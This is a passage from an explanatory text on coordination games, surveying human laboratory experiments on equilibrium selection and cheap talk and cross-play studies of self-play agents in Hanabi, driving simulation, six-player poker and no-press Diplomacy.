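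Suppose 15 people choose 7 and one cautious person chooses 1. The cautious person gets 0.20 − 0.10 + 0.60 = $0.70, and each of the others gets 0.20 − 0.70 + 0.60 = $0.10. The group's total falls from $20.80 to $2.20. A player who chooses 7 in the best equilibrium therefore has a vulnerability of $1.20, the drop from $1.30 to $0.10. Choosing 1 guarantees $0.70, the maximin value, so the player could avoid half of that loss.

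*Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) reports that 31% of players chose an effort of 7 in the first round and only 2% chose 1. Efforts then fell quickly. By the tenth round, 72% of players chose 1, and it was the most common choice in every group.

The players seem to have understood the game. Some of the groups later played a version in which effort cost nothing, so choosing 7 could never lower a player's earnings. In the first round 84% chose 7, and by the fifth 96% did. The experimenters then restored the cost, and within five rounds 84% of players had dropped to 1, even though nearly all of them had just been choosing 7.

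Some of the same people later played in pairs, with the same payoffs. When partners stayed together, 90% of players reached 7 within seven rounds. When everyone got a new partner each round, 37% chose 7 at first and there was no clear trend afterwards. Both versions had two players, so group size can't explain the difference. Crawford suggests that people with a fixed partner chose partly to influence what that partner would do later, which there is little point in doing with a stranger.

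### Why the large groups ended at 1

In a larger group, a player needs more confidence in each of the others to choose 7. Suppose, for simplicity, that the others choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 pays $1.30 if everyone else does the same and $0.10 otherwise, while choosing 1 always pays $0.70. Choosing 7 is therefore better only if the chance that everyone else chooses 7 is above 50%. With one partner, that partner has to be more than 50% likely to choose 7. With 15 others who choose independently, each has to be more than about 95.5% likely to do so, because 0.955¹⁵ is roughly one half. The vulnerability of choosing 7 is $1.20 in both cases, but the loss is far more likely in the large group.

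Crawford's 1997 paper also explains why efforts kept falling. In his model, each player moves part of the way from their own last effort towards the lowest effort in the group, with some random variation. Suppose five players choose 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, an average of 5. If each moves halfway towards the lowest effort, 3, the average drops to 4. Random variation then puts someone below the rest again, and the others move towards that player's effort. Crawford's estimates suggest that this variation was large at first and shrank to nothing as people learned to predict one another, after which the group stayed at whatever effort it had reached.

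The downward pull disappears if payoffs depend on the median effort instead of the lowest. Van Huyck and his co-authors tried this in 1991 with groups of nine. Each group settled at or near its first-round median, even though that median varied between groups and was usually below 7.

These groups resemble separate self-play runs that settle on different conventions. In the main version of the median game, a player's payoff in dollars was

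0.10 × median − 0.05 × (median − own effort)² + 0.60.

Someone whose group had settled on 5 would earn $1.10 a round, but only $0.70 if they moved to a group that had settled on 3 and kept choosing 5. The experimenters did not move people between groups this way, and a real person would probably adjust after a round or two. An agent that had stopped learning would keep earning 40 cents a round less than before.

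### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Strangers would not have this problem if they could all work out which equilibrium to play. In 1988 Harsanyi and the economist Reinhard Selten published a theory meant to identify that equilibrium from the payoffs alone. It relies on two principles, payoff dominance and risk dominance. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if every player does better in it than in the other equilibria. It is risk-dominant, roughly, if its strategies remain best responses for a wider range of beliefs about the other players.

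In the stag hunt, the outcome where both hunt stag is payoff-dominant because each hunter gets 4, compared with 2 when both hunt hare. The outcome where both hunt hare is risk-dominant because hare is the better choice unless the partner is more than two-thirds likely to hunt stag. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance when the two principles led to different outcomes.

Crawford compared both principles with first-round choices in van Huyck and colleagues' games. Someone choosing one of the seven effort levels at random would match a prediction 14% of the time.

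| Game | Prediction with payoff dominance first | Share who chose it | Prediction without that priority | Share who chose it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest effort counts, large group | 7 | 31% | 1 | 2% |
| Lowest effort counts, random pairs | 7 | 37% | 4 | 17% |
| Median counts, main version | 7 | 15% | 7 | 15% |
| Median counts, no pay unless effort equals it | 7 | 52% | 7 | 52% |
| Median counts, all equilibria pay the same | 4 | 41% | 4 | 41% |

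Payoff dominance does better than chance in most of these games, but it never predicts much more than half of the choices. Risk dominance predicts first-round choices very poorly in the large-group game, although most players had reached its prediction ten rounds later. In the main median game, both principles predict 7, but only 15% of people chose it. A player who relied on either principle to predict a stranger's first move would often have been wrong.

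People also respond to options that play no part in either principle. *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games*, a 1987 working paper by Ross, Cooper and colleagues that the *American Economic Review* published in 1990, reports that players did not always reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Changing the payoffs of a dominated strategy, one that is always worse than some other strategy, could also change which equilibrium they reached. Ross, Cooper and colleagues favour the explanation that players initially think their opponent might be a cooperative person who would choose such a strategy anyway.

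A hypothetical addition to the stag hunt shows how this could happen. Suppose each hunter can also share supplies, which always earns that hunter less than hunting hare. If one hunter shares, the other earns 10 by hunting hare and nothing by hunting stag. Against a partner who hunts stag with probability 0.8 and hare with probability 0.2, hunting stag earns 3.2 on average and hunting hare earns 2.8. If the partner still hunts stag with probability 0.8 but hunts hare with probability 0.1 and shares with probability 0.1, hunting stag still earns 3.2, but hunting hare earns 2.4 + 0.2 + 1 = 3.6 and becomes the better choice.

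### Focal points

Neither principle determines which side of the road to choose in the driving game, because keeping left and keeping right have the same payoffs and the same risks. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people solve such problems by looking for a focal point, an option that stands out and that each expects the other to notice. For example, two people who must name the same whole number might both say 1 because it comes first. Schelling compared finding focal points by theory alone to proving by formal deduction that a joke is funny, and he doubted that it could be done.

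Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested this idea in games where players only had to match, and found cases that supported Schelling. The last row of the table above is further evidence. All seven equilibria in that game had the same payoff, yet 41% of people chose 4, the middle number, about three times as many as chance would predict. Focal points clearly help, but two people drawn at random from such a population would both choose 4 only about 17% of the time, which is still low for a player who needs a particular stranger to match.

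Labels are less reliable when the players prefer different equilibria. They also work only if people find the same option obvious, and the British and French drivers do not.

### Aumann's argument about agreements

Strangers who can talk might agree on an equilibrium, but Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that such an agreement does not necessarily enforce itself, even though neither player gains by switching alone. His example was a game much like the stag hunt.

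| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Row plays A** | 7, 7 | 8, 0 |
| **Row plays B** | 0, 8 | 9, 9 |

Both playing B is the best equilibrium, and both playing A is the safe one. Suppose the players agree on B. Row wants Column to play B whether or not Row intends to keep the agreement, because Row then earns 9 instead of 0 by playing B, or 8 instead of 7 by playing A. Row would therefore promise B in either case, so Aumann concluded that the agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

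Aumann's argument applies to the stag hunt but not to every coordination game. In the stag hunt, a hare hunter earns 3 if the partner goes after the stag and 2 otherwise, and so has a reason to promise to hunt the stag too. In the driving game, a driver who intends to keep right gains nothing by promising to keep left, so a promise to keep left is believable. According to *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000), Aumann's reasoning persuaded Harsanyi, who wrote in 1995 that he would now use only risk dominance to choose between equilibria.

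The promise can still work, even though a liar would have made it too, provided that both players expect it to work. If Row expects Column to believe it and play B, Row's best choice is also B. Whether people do expect such promises to work is an empirical question.

### Charness's experiment

Charness tested Aumann's claim with students in Barcelona. Choosing A earned 70 points against A and 80 against B. Choosing B earned 90 against B but 50, 10 or 0 against A, depending on the set of payoffs used. Participants played ten rounds in groups of six, were randomly paired anew each round, and never learned who their partners were. In some sessions, one member of each pair first sent a written note announcing A or B.

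| Order of events | Both played B | Both played A | Mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Note, then choice | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Choice, then note | 38% | 44% | 18% |
| No note | 16% | 47% | 37% |

Without notes, strangers averaged about 59 points in the second version and 67 in the riskiest one, even though every equilibrium in these games yields at least 70 and anyone could guarantee 70 by playing A. Those who tried for 90 usually met someone who had chosen the safe option, A, and got 10 points or nothing.

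A note sent before the sender chose made a large difference, contrary to Aumann's prediction. About 95% of the notes announced B, and roughly 94% of the senders who announced B then played it. To test whether people were simply keeping their word, Charness ran the same procedure with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player always earns more by choosing A, although both would earn more if they both chose B. In that game, 79% of senders announced B, but only about one in ten of them played it. People were therefore willing to break a written promise when they could earn more by doing so.

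Trusting the note still carried some risk. In the version where B earned nothing against A, a player had to be at least 87.5% sure that the partner would play B for B to be worth choosing over A. Senders announced B in 89 notes in that version, and 79 of them, just under 89%, were true. At that rate, a receiver whose partner announced B could expect about 80 points from playing B and 79 from playing A.

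When senders had to choose before writing the note, behaviour varied widely between groups. Two of the six groups played B almost all the time, two soon played almost only A, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. In Charness's strictest statistical test, this treatment did not differ significantly from the one without notes. Aumann's logic doesn't depend on the order, but people seem to suspect a note more readily when the sender has already chosen.

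Promises were less effective in a study by Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), which Charness describes. Both players sent messages before playing a game of Aumann's type. They announced B 81% of the time but played it only 42% of the time. Without messages, they played it 19% of the time. When Charness repeated the game with one-way written notes, 84% of pairs reached the better equilibrium. He suggests that two-way messages may be harder to interpret, or that the two groups of students had different expectations of one another, but he could not establish the cause. On this evidence, Aumann was wrong that promises have no effect, but right that a promise alone doesn't guarantee the better equilibrium.

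Players can also reveal their expectations by paying to take part. In 1993, Van Huyck and his co-authors auctioned nine places in the median game among 18 people before each round. Bidding pushed the price so high that players could recover it only if everyone chose 7, and all eight groups then reached 7 within three to five rounds. None of the six comparable groups without an auction did. The auction may have helped partly by selecting optimists, but Crawford argues that selection alone would not have produced such good results.

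### How far the results carry over

Crawford notes that researchers have found similar coordination failures in many related experiments, so they are not limited to one laboratory. It is less clear how common they are elsewhere, and some economists think they are the exception. The minimum-effort game with 16 players is unusually hard because one player who chooses low effort can reduce everyone's payoff.

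The stakes were also small. A two-hour session of the minimum-effort game could pay from $5.74 to $35.30, and Charness's participants earned about $10 on average. People might think harder about a larger sum, but they might also be less willing to risk it on a stranger. Outside the laboratory, people can often talk at length or rely on reputation, which should make coordination easier. But real situations are rarely as simple as a payoff table that everyone has read, and strangers may have less in common than students at the same university.

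Repetition matters most when comparing these results with vulnerability, because vulnerability assumes that a player's strategy stays fixed, while participants could change theirs after every round. The early rounds are therefore the closest match. In the first two rounds of Charness's games without notes, more than half of all choices were B, and over a third of pairs mismatched. Mismatches became less common later, mainly because people stopped choosing B. By the last two rounds, 55% of pairs had settled for the safe 70 points.

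## Experiments that pair separately trained agents

The definition of vulnerability assumes that a strategy stays fixed, which is true of a program once researchers stop training it but not of people in a laboratory. Researchers can also repeat the training many times to produce new partners that learned under the same conditions.

### The cross-play matrix

The training runs in a cross-play test usually differ only in their random seed. In a two-player game, each run produces one strategy for player 1 and one for player 2. In a cross-play matrix, the entry in row i and column j is the average score when player 1 comes from run i and player 2 from run j. Scores on the diagonal are self-play scores, because both players come from the same run, and the rest are cross-play scores. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) subtract the average cross-play score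 from the average self-play score and treat a large gap as a sign that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions.

One example is a small game from *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025). Two players choose at the same time, and both get the payoff in the table.

| | Partner plays a | Partner plays b | Partner plays c |
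| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Play a** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Play b** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Play c** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Options a and b differ only in their labels, so separate runs can settle on different ones. Suppose three runs end with both players choosing a, and a fourth ends with both choosing b. The cross-play matrix is then:

| | Player 2 from run 1 | Player 2 from run 2 | Player 2 from run 3 | Player 2 from run 4 |
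| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Player 1 from run 1** | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| **Player 1 from run 2** | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| **Player 1 from run 3** | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| **Player 1 from run 4** | −2 | −2 | −2 | 2 |

The diagonal averages 2 and the other twelve scores average 0, so the gap is 2.

As in a payoff table, player 1's vulnerability comes from comparing scores within a row. If S′ contains only the partners in the matrix, the vulnerability of player 1 from run i is the diagonal score in row i minus the lowest score in that row. For run 1 this is 2 − (−2) = 4. The average loss with a partner from another run is only 4/3, because two of the three other partners also choose a. The average loss can therefore be small even when one partner causes a large loss.

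The matrix may also miss the worst partner altogether. For each player,

average loss with other runs ≤ largest loss in the matrix ≤ vulnerability to all opponents.

The last step holds because adding opponents to S′ can lower the worst payoff but never raise it. If each run is equally likely to end at a or b, all four runs end at the same option one time in eight. When that happens, every score in the matrix is 2 and the largest measured loss is 0, although the vulnerability to all opponents is still 4. Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several separate values, so a test with few runs can miss a whole cluster.

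Measurement error can make an agent's worst result look worse than it is. Each score is an average over a limited number of games, and an agent's lowest score is more likely than its others to be partly due to bad luck.

Option c guarantees a score of 1 with any partner. Forkel and colleagues point out that, in a large population, agents that each reached the best self-play score of 2 would average 0 with one another, so they would do worse than agents that always chose c.

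### Losses in grid games

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues made an early measurement of this kind in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They trained pairs of agents with independent reinforcement learning, in which each agent treats the other as part of its environment. They used the term "joint policy correlation" for the problem that two strategies learned together can come to depend on each other.

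The agents moved around a grid and could see only 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. In laser tag, an agent scored a point by hitting the other twice with a beam of light, which sent the other back to a starting position. In gathering, agents got a point for each apple they collected. In pathfind, each agent got a point once both had reached their destinations.

Lanctot and colleagues filled each matrix with averages over 100 games, adding the two agents' rewards together. They then computed the proportional loss,

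(D − O) / D,

where D is the average of the diagonal and O is the average of the other entries. A value of 0.25 means that agents from different runs earned a quarter less than agents from the same run.

| Game and map | Same run (D) | Different runs (O) | Proportional loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 61% |
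| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2% |

The percentages follow from the two averages. For the middle map, Lanctot and colleagues print a slightly higher figure, 62.5%.

In laser tag, the loss was greater on larger maps, where more of the map lay outside an agent's view. This is plausibly because an agent with a limited view has to guess where the other agent is, and it learned to guess from the habits of a single partner. Lanctot and colleagues noticed similar effects with a second learning algorithm, so the problem was not specific to the first.

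They presume that gathering and pathfind avoided the loss because those games require no coordination. But an agent in pathfind earns nothing unless its partner also reaches its destination, so its payoff does depend on the partner. The game seems to lack a choice between incompatible ways of playing, so a partner that reliably reaches its own destination is as good as any other.

These percentages average over partners and add the two players' rewards together, so they don't measure vulnerability. In this game, one player's gain can offset part of the other's loss. If one agent earned 20 points less with a new partner and the partner earned 10 more, the total would fall by only 10.

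### Hanabi and the meaning of a hint

In laser tag, it is hard to say what the agents had learned to expect of each other. This is easier to study in Hanabi, the card game that Tiny Hanabi simplifies, because its two to five players have to communicate. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a test for artificial intelligence.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The players try to build one stack per colour, from 1 to 5, and score a point for every card on a stack, so the maximum score is 25. They hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees everyone's hand except their own.

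On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- Give a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand. Each hint uses up one of the group's eight tokens.
- Discard a card, which recovers a token.
- Play a card. If it isn't the next one its stack needs, the group loses a life. After three lost lives the game ends with a score of 0.

Identifying a card completely usually takes two hints, one for colour and one for rank. Bard and colleagues calculate that a group can give at most 29 hints in a game, which is too few to fully identify all 25 cards it wants to play. Good players therefore use hints to convey more than their literal content. For example, your partner might tell you that one of your cards is red when the red stack is empty. Taken literally, the hint could refer to any red card, but if your partner would only mention a red card that you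 could play at once, it must be a 1.

The extra meaning is partly arbitrary. Another group could agree that a colour hint means "keep this card" and a rank hint means "play it". Self-play can settle on either rule, much as it can settle on either side of the road. If an agent happens to play cards slightly more often after colour hints, its copy does better by giving colour hints for playable cards, which makes it even more rewarding to play cards after colour hints. As in Tiny Hanabi, each rule works perfectly as long as no player has learned the other one.

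Once a group has a rule for using hints, one player can't easily improve it alone. A hint's meaning depends on the other situations in which players give it, so changing its use in one situation confuses the partner in the rest. Bard and colleagues describe an extreme case, an equilibrium in which nobody tries to convey anything and everyone ignores the hints, so no player gains by starting to communicate.

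People can find a rule that strangers share more easily than self-play agents can. According to Bard and colleagues, even beginners point out playable cards in their first game of Hanabi, and they play cards that a hint has only partly identified, because they think about why their partner gave the hint.

### Hanabi scores, then and now

Bard and colleagues tested the learning methods of the time and found that agents did reasonably well with the partners they had trained with, though generally not as well as the best hand-written programs. The agents were unreliable with other partners. A year later, *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) introduced the term "zero-shot coordination" for the field's goal, along with a first training method for it.

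Forkel and colleagues published much more recent scores. They used independent PPO, a standard algorithm, and varied the entropy coefficient, which sets how strongly training rewards an agent for keeping its choices random. After training, the agents always took their most probable action. In the table, the low coefficient is 0.01 and the high one is 0.05, or 0.08 with five players.

| Players | Low: self-play | Low: cross-play | High: self-play | High: cross-play |
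| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With the low coefficient, agents from different runs scored 37% lower together than in self-play in the two-player game, and about 99% lower with four or five players. The high coefficient almost eliminated the two-player loss and lowered the self-play score by 0.03 points. Choosing by self-play score alone would have favored the low coefficient for every game size from two to five players.

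Two-player cross-play at the low setting had a standard error of 1.89 points, because the researchers trained only four runs for each setting (five for the five-player game) and some pairs scored far higher than others. This variation is much too small to explain the difference between the settings. Forkel and colleagues chose a coefficient of 0.05 for the two-player game because it had the best cross-play in earlier runs. They then trained new agents to get the scores in the table, in case that coefficient had done well by luck.

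The losses at the low setting probably grow with the number of players because each player is an agent from a different training run. If each run were equally likely to reach either of two conventions, two players would share a convention half the time, but five would all share one only one time in 16.

A high coefficient does not work in every game. In Yokai, a newer test of cooperation with unfamiliar partners, the gap closed only when the coefficient was too high for the agents to learn to play effectively.

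### Where in the game agents depend on a convention

A drop in score suggests that the partners' conventions differ, but it doesn't show which conventions they use. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, look for conventions in individual plays. For each card played, they compute the exact probability that the play will fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player can see. They then subtract the actual failure rate of such plays and call the difference the convention gap.

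Suppose no cards are on the table, and a player knows only that one of their cards is red and can see no other red cards. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, so the literal probability of failure is 70%. If players who act on such hints fail only 1% of the time, the convention gap is 69 percentage points. Either the hint conveyed more than the colour, or the partner gave it only for playable cards, which has the same effect.

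Fukushima and Puphal applied the measure to agents trained with off-belief learning at five levels. Level 1 agents learn to interpret past actions only by their literal content, and agents at each later level can infer more from them. The overall gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5.

Playing a card immediately after the partner had hinted its colour accounted for three quarters of the gap at level 5. These plays made up 40% of all plays. Based on the literal meaning of the hints, they should have failed 41.1% of the time, but they failed 0.8% of the time. The gap was largest in the middle of the game, at 36.7 points, compared with less than 7 in the first few turns and near the end.

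A rough calculation from these numbers suggests how a score can collapse. A level 5 agent averages about 24 points in self-play, which takes at least 24 successful plays, and about ten of them follow a colour hint. If a new partner's colour hints carried only their literal content, about four of those ten plays would fail, and three failures end the game with a score of zero. The agents that scored near zero in Forkel and colleagues' tests came from a different algorithm, so this calculation may not apply to them.

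However, a large convention gap does not by itself make an agent vulnerable to partners from other runs. Forkel and colleagues trained their own off-belief agents up to level 6, and these scored 24.35 in self-play and 24.30 in cross-play. The scores were nearly equal because separate runs learned compatible conventions. The convention gap shows where an agent depends on its partner, but cross-play is needed to test whether a particular partner acts as the agent expects.

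Human players depended on conventions even more, with a gap of 26.2 points in 425 games from an online platform. They matched the level 5 agents on immediate responses to colour hints, and most of the remaining difference came from hints about one card that convey information about another. In one such move, the finesse, a hint about one card means that a player should play a different card from an agreed position.

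| Playing after a colour hint on a different card | People | Level 5 agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all plays | 2.64% | 0.28% |
| Convention gap, in percentage points | 61.3 | 13.7 |

When people played an unhinted card right after such a hint, the literal content of the hints implied a 69.6% chance of failure, but only 5.7% of these plays failed. A person who tried a finesse with a level 5 agent would probably be disappointed. The players came from a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so other people may rely less on such conventions.

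Fukushima and Puphal also tested what happens when agents can't use a convention. They blocked level 5 agents from playing a card in a chosen situation and made them take their next-best action. Because blocking any play causes disruption, they compared the result with blocking equally frequent plays at random.

Blocking one situation usually lowered the score only slightly. The situation that contributed most to the gap made up 12.6% of plays, but blocking it lowered the score by only 0.39 points, and random blocks accounted for 0.27 of that. Blocking the top eight situations together lowered the score by 1.84 points, more than twice the 0.77-point total from blocking them separately. When the agents could not respond to a colour hint at once, for example, they often played the card a turn later.

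So partners who disagree about one convention may be able to work around it, while partners who disagree about many at once lose much more. But a blocked play is less harmful than a misunderstanding. The agents in this test still shared the same conventions, so neither misread the other's hints.

### A case where cross-play cost nothing

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) found that learning to drive by self-play produced almost no incompatible habits. Their method, NOMAD, starts with a program that imitates recorded human drivers in one city. The program then practises by self-play in a simulation of another city, using that city's map but no recordings of its drivers. The main test moved the program from Boston, where people drive on the right, to Singapore, where they drive on the left.

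Wang and colleagues trained five runs for each of three pairs of cities and built five-by-five cross-play matrices from versions saved during training. A car succeeded if it reached its goal within a nine-second scene. In the best Singapore version, cars succeeded 94.3% of the time in both self-play and cross-play. Across the 48 saved versions they tested, the average success rates in self-play and cross-play never differed by more than half a percentage point.

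NOMAD uses independent PPO, as Forkel and colleagues did, so the learning algorithm can't explain why the driving agents avoided the losses seen in Hanabi. Wang and colleagues credit the shared starting point. Every run began as a copy of the same imitation program, and a penalty discouraged it from moving far from that program during self-play. They argue that this kept all the runs close to the same human style of driving.

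The explanation fits the simple driving game, where the starting strategy determines which side self-play reaches, but only if that strategy clearly favors one side. In Ge and colleagues' majority vote, runs that began from the same nearly even split still ended at different options.

The test doesn't isolate this cause, because all the runs in the matrices shared the same starting program and penalty. Two other features of the simulation may also have helped, although Wang and colleagues don't offer them as explanations. One is that the map specifies the direction of traffic, so the agents never had to settle which side of the road to drive on, where the French and British drivers differ.

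The other is that the cars rarely interacted. Half of the test scenes had three vehicles or fewer, and the nearest one was typically 27 metres away. In the scenes used for self-play, it was typically 124 metres away. Before practising in Singapore, the program left the road in 36.0% of cases and collided in only 3.9%, so it mostly had to learn to stay on the road. An agent that rarely meets its partner loses little when paired with a new one, as in the apple-gathering game, so crowded junctions would be a harder test.

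### Partners beyond the matrix

In these matrices, the same code trained both agents in every pair. Wolski and colleagues tested whether that makes cross-play too easy. They trained agents with other-play in Yokai and varied details that two programmers might handle differently, such as the number of neural network layers and how the learning rate changes over time. Agents from the same version of the code averaged 4.89 points in cross-play, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error.

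This result is encouraging for researchers who can train only one version, but it comes from a single game and a training method designed to avoid arbitrary conventions. Wolski and colleagues also discarded half of their 22 versions because the agents played too poorly with their own partners. Every partner came from the same training method, so the result is weak evidence about programs of a different design.

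Wang and colleagues also had their program control one car while the others followed the recorded paths of human drivers, and its success rate fell. They suggest that the program had learned to merge and give way in a way that relied on other cars responding in kind. A cross-play matrix can't reveal this reliance if every run has learned it, because each partner then responds as the others need it to. But the recorded cars couldn't react, so they would have been difficult partners even for a program without this reliance.

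## Self-play systems against outside opponents in poker, Diplomacy, Overcooked and Go

People, and programs trained to beat one particular victim, are tougher opponents for a self-play system than agents from separate runs of the same code. Researchers have tested self-play systems against such outsiders in four games that differ in what theory guarantees. An equilibrium strategy would be safe against any opponent in Go, but that guarantee does not extend to six-player poker or seven-player Diplomacy. In Overcooked, two cooks share every reward, like the two drivers in the driving game. The results do not simply follow from whether a game has the guarantee, since the poker program won without it and the Go program lost in a game that has it.

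### Pluribus in six-player poker

Brown and Sandholm (2019) built a program called Pluribus to play six-player no-limit Texas hold 'em, the most common form of poker. Their goal was to beat top professionals consistently, not to find an equilibrium, because if six players each computed an equilibrium separately, their combined strategies might not be one. Their example is a game in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, wherever on the ring it starts, so players who choose their equilibria separately will probably end up unevenly spaced.

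Pluribus first learned a complete strategy, the blueprint, by self-play from a random start and without any human hands as data. The training used a form of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the method behind MacQueen and Wright's poker agents. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The program picks one of the six players as the learner and simulates a hand with everyone's current strategies.
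2. At each of the learner's decisions, it works out how much more or less every other action would have earned. It can do this because it knows all six strategies.
3. It adds these differences to running totals, and the learner then chooses actions with higher totals more often.

Texas hold 'em has too many situations to handle one by one, so Pluribus considers only 1 to 14 bet sizes at a time and groups similar hands together. Training took eight days on a single server and cost about $144 in rented computing.

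Pluribus relies on the blueprint mainly in the first of the four betting rounds. After that, it searches for a better strategy for the hand in progress, looking a limited way ahead. The difficulty is predicting what the players will do beyond the point where the search stops. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player assumes the opponent will always choose each option a third of the time. Always playing rock then looks as good as any other strategy, but it loses to an opponent who switches to paper.

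Pluribus's search therefore lets every player choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand: the blueprint and three versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. In the terms used for vulnerability, the search allows for a small set S′ of strategies instead of the single strategy each opponent had in training.

Brown and Sandholm ran two trials with professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. The table gives Pluribus's winnings in thousandths of a big blind, a compulsory bet of fixed size.

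| | Five professionals and one Pluribus | One professional and five copies of Pluribus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professionals | 13, taking turns | 2, playing separately |
| Hands | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Pluribus's average win per hand | 48 | 32 |
| Standard error | 25 | 15 |

A win of 48 is about one big blind every 21 hands, which Brown and Sandholm consider a very high rate against players this good. The result is still uncertain, even though they used a statistical method to remove much of the luck. It passes their one-sided test (p = 0.028), but a two-sided 95% interval would run from about −1 to 97.

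Only the trial with five professionals resembles the situation in the definition of vulnerability, where one player keeps its strategy and all the others change. Pluribus breaks even on average across the six seats in self-play, so its win of 48 suggests that facing these new opponents did not lower its result. The trial with five copies comes closer to testing the equilibrium condition, because only one player departs from the copies' strategy. Both professionals lost money by departing, although one of the losses could have been due to luck.

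The professionals had an incentive to play well because they shared $50,000 according to their results. All the players kept the same aliases for twelve days, so the professionals could study one another's habits and Pluribus's. Pluribus does not adapt to its opponents, so they could have kept exploiting any weakness they found. But the trial did not test how well five players could do by working together against it. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that good players stay in a part of hold 'em that is close to a sum of two-player contests. That would help explain why Pluribus did well, but these matches don't test the conjecture either.

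### DORA in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is also competitive, but players can hardly win it without help. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and anyone who controls 18 wins. Each turn, all the players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold, move, or support another unit, including another player's. In the "no-press" version, the players cannot talk.

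In a draw, each player's score is the square of its number of centres, divided by the sum of the squared centre counts of all players. The scores always add up to 100%, so seven equally good players average 14.3% each.

Conventions matter in Diplomacy because a support order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports. Suppose two players want to attack a third. One has to move and the other has to support that move, but either can take either role. If both move or both offer support, the attack will probably fail, and without talking, each can only guess which role the other will take.

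Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA by self-play from a random start, with no human games. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders on a turn, so one neural network proposes a short list of them. A second network estimates each player's expected score from a position. DORA uses these estimates to compute an approximate equilibrium for the current turn, and both networks learn from the result. To find good orders missing from the list, DORA makes small changes to listed orders and adds any that would do better against the current equilibrium.

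Bakhtin and colleagues tested DORA by playing one copy of it against six copies of another program, and one copy of that program against six of DORA. The other programs were DipNet, which imitates human games; SearchBot, which adds a search to such imitation; and HumanDNVI-NPU, which started from human play and then improved through self-play.

| Other program | One DORA against six of them | One of them against six DORAs |
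| --- | --- | --- |
| DipNet | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| DORA from another training run | 7.5% | 3.2% |

DORA averages 14.3% against copies of itself. It scored 3.3 points lower against six SearchBots and 12.1 points lower against six copies of HumanDNVI-NPU, so its vulnerability is at least 12.1 points out of a possible 14.3.

DORA and HumanDNVI-NPU each did very badly as the lone outsider among copies of the other, so neither was simply the better player. A low score for only one of them wouldn't have shown that conventions clashed, because a weak player would also lose to six strong ones. The second DORA run is stronger evidence of a clash, because it differed from the first only in its random seed. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that separate runs may reach different equilibria, and that self-play alone may not be enough to surpass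 people at this game.

DORA scored more than an equal share against six copies of DipNet, mainly because DipNet is weak. SearchBot scored 49.4% against the same opponents, more than twice DORA's score.

### Diplodocus and the penalty for unusual play

A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, presented a successor called Diplodocus. Its self-play includes a penalty for departing from human play. On each turn, a player tries to maximise

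expected score − λ × D(π, τ).

π is the player's strategy for the turn, and τ is a fixed imitation of what people do in that position. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when π and τ are the same and large when the player often chooses actions that people rarely choose. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose people choose one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. With λ at 0.1, the player chooses both equally often only if the rarer action's expected score is higher by 0.1 × ln 9, or about 22 percentage points. With λ at 0.0001, about 0.02 percentage points is enough.

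In training, Diplodocus draws each player's λ at random, so some players stay close to human habits while others mostly pursue a high score. In a real game, it uses a low λ itself but still models the other players as a mixture of these types. This lets it respond to human habits without copying all of people's mistakes.

The Diplomacy results also help separate two possible reasons why the NOMAD driving agents kept compatible habits: their human-like starting point and the penalty for moving away from it. In Diplomacy, a human starting point alone was not enough. In the 2022 experiments, a program called DNVI started from human play but had no penalty for moving away from it. It drifted away from human moves during training and averaged 15% in a mixed population of programs, compared with 29% and 28% for two versions of Diplodocus.

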